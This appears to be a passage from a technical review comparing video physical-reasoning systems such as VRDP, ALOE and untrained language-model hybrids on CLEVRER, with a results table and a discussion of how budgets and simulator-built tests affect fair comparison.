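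Zhang and colleagues compared the programs only with learning methods, not with a planner that searched in the environment's code. Such a planner would have the same rules as the language model without needing to read them, and the results don't show how much of the programs' success it could match.

### VRDP and ALOE on CLEVRER

For questions about videos, the alternatives to a hybrid are systems trained for a single test. Two of them scored high on CLEVRER, which asks about videos of colliding objects, before current kinds of hybrids existed.

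*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) presents ALOE, which has no simulator and no built-in physical laws. One network splits each video frame into objects and represents each object as a list of numbers. A transformer then processes the objects from all frames together with the words of the question. During training, the transformer also had to fill in hidden objects, which forced it to learn how things move. Without this training task, accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 75.6% to 68.7%.

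VRDP does contain a physics engine. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*, trained one part to recognise objects and another to translate questions into short programs. The engine is differentiable, which means that it also calculates how the simulated motion would change if a parameter changed slightly. For the sliding puck, the stopping distance $d$ changes with the friction coefficient $c$ at the rate

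$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial c} = -\frac{d}{c}$$

At $c = 0.2$ the simulated puck slides 1.02 metres, so the distance changes by −5.1 metres per unit of $c$. The puck slides 0.20 metres too far, so $c$ should increase by about 0.20/5.1 = 0.04, which gives a new guess of 0.24. One more step gives 0.25, the right value. An optimizer that uses only the error, and not this rate, needs many more guesses when there are many parameters.

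VRDP's accuracy also depended on the order of fitting. It answered 49.6% of counterfactual questions correctly when it fitted everything at once, and 84.3% when it first fitted the motion up to the first collision and then fitted masses and bounciness over gradually longer stretches of video.

The published scores come from different videos. VRDP's are from CLEVRER's test set, and its paper lists ALOE's published scores beside them. Zeng et al. and Yang et al. tested their untrained hybrids on 1,000 validation videos. The same generator made both sets, so a rough comparison is reasonable. The hybrids' overall scores also leave out simple descriptive questions, so the last column shows every overall score recalculated with the hybrids' mix of questions (about 40% explanatory, 16% predictive and 44% counterfactual).

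| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | Overall, same mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRDP, best version | 91.9% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| ALOE | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% | 85.7% |
| Asking the World | 83.9% | 88.6% | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| VRDP, objects found without labels | 82.4% | 83.8% | 75.7% | 79.7% |
| PhysMind | 77.0% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 72.6% |

The best untrained hybrid is therefore about 8 points behind a system from 2021. (Pokora and Zhao give lower scores for the older systems, 82.0% for VRDP and 79.0% for ALOE, but these don't match the overall scores in the original papers.) On counterfactual questions, Asking the World scores about the same as ALOE, which was trained on CLEVRER's questions and answers.

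### Accuracy or breadth?

Hybrids have no accuracy advantage on CLEVRER, but Asking the World also extends to ropes, cloth, fluids and real footage without any training. VRDP's engine handles circles and rectangles sliding on a flat surface, and would have to be rebuilt for cloth. ALOE is more flexible. The same network also did well on tests of hidden objects and causal inference, but it had to be trained on each. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) still uses ALOE to answer CLEVRER questions, and trains it on that dataset first. None of these studies trained ALOE on ropes and fluids, so it might beat the hybrid there too, but it would need training data to be collected first.

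Some of this breadth comes from the simulator, not the language model. Ding, Chen and colleagues used only 25 videos to teach both older systems, VRDP and ALOE, the new words "heavier" and "lighter", then asked them what would have happened if an object had been heavier. VRDP answered 75.6% of the questions correctly and ALOE 26.7%. VRDP, which has no language model, only had to change a mass and rerun the simulation.

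### Budgets, rules and engines

The systems being compared often use different amounts of computing. *RF-Agent* and *MLREF* compare their methods with Eureka at a budget of 80, the size of one of Eureka's five original searches. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-6 Astra but allowed only two rounds of two candidates, to match the training its own system received. The comparison is fair at that small budget, but beating four candidates is little evidence of how the system would compare with a full search. *RDA* gave Eureka the same language model and training budget as its own method, which makes the effect of the visual analysis easier to isolate.

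Zhang and colleagues compare the programs with reinforcement learning by counting steps in the environment. That is the right measure when each trial wears out a real robot, but steps in a fast simulator take little time. The language model cost between $0.91 and $26.17 per task in the four groups of online tasks. The paper doesn't report what reinforcement learning cost, so it is unclear whether the programs were cheaper overall.

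One side may also receive rules that the other doesn't. In a set of instruction-following mazes, the coding agent solved every task from the source code with no demonstrations, while the best learning method averaged 65% after 2,000 demonstrations per task. This shows that the rules were enough for the language model, but not that it learns better from the same information. VRDP's test of "heavier" has a milder version of this problem. The answer key was made by multiplying an object's mass by five, and VRDP used the same factor in its simulation. A system that took "heavier" to mean twice the mass could have predicted the motion perfectly for that mass and still been marked wrong.

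A test made with a simulator favours systems that contain a simulator. MuJoCo produced both the hints given to the language model in Mind's Eye and the correct answers used to score it. CLEVRER gives less of an advantage, because VRDP and Asking the World use their own engines. However, its objects are all the same size and never bounce upwards, and VRDP's two-dimensional engine relies on this. On videos of real billiards, VRDP answered 80.6% of questions correctly, compared with 72.2% for the best of five learned predictors. These percentages are consistent with a test of 36 questions, in which case the difference was three questions.

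The coding agent read the same code that ran the test, so the match was exact. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the method with digital twins, which are simulated copies of real systems, but warn that the programs could be unreliable if the copy differs from the original. They changed the rewards, the field of view and the number of units, but never gave the agent code whose physics differed from the test's.
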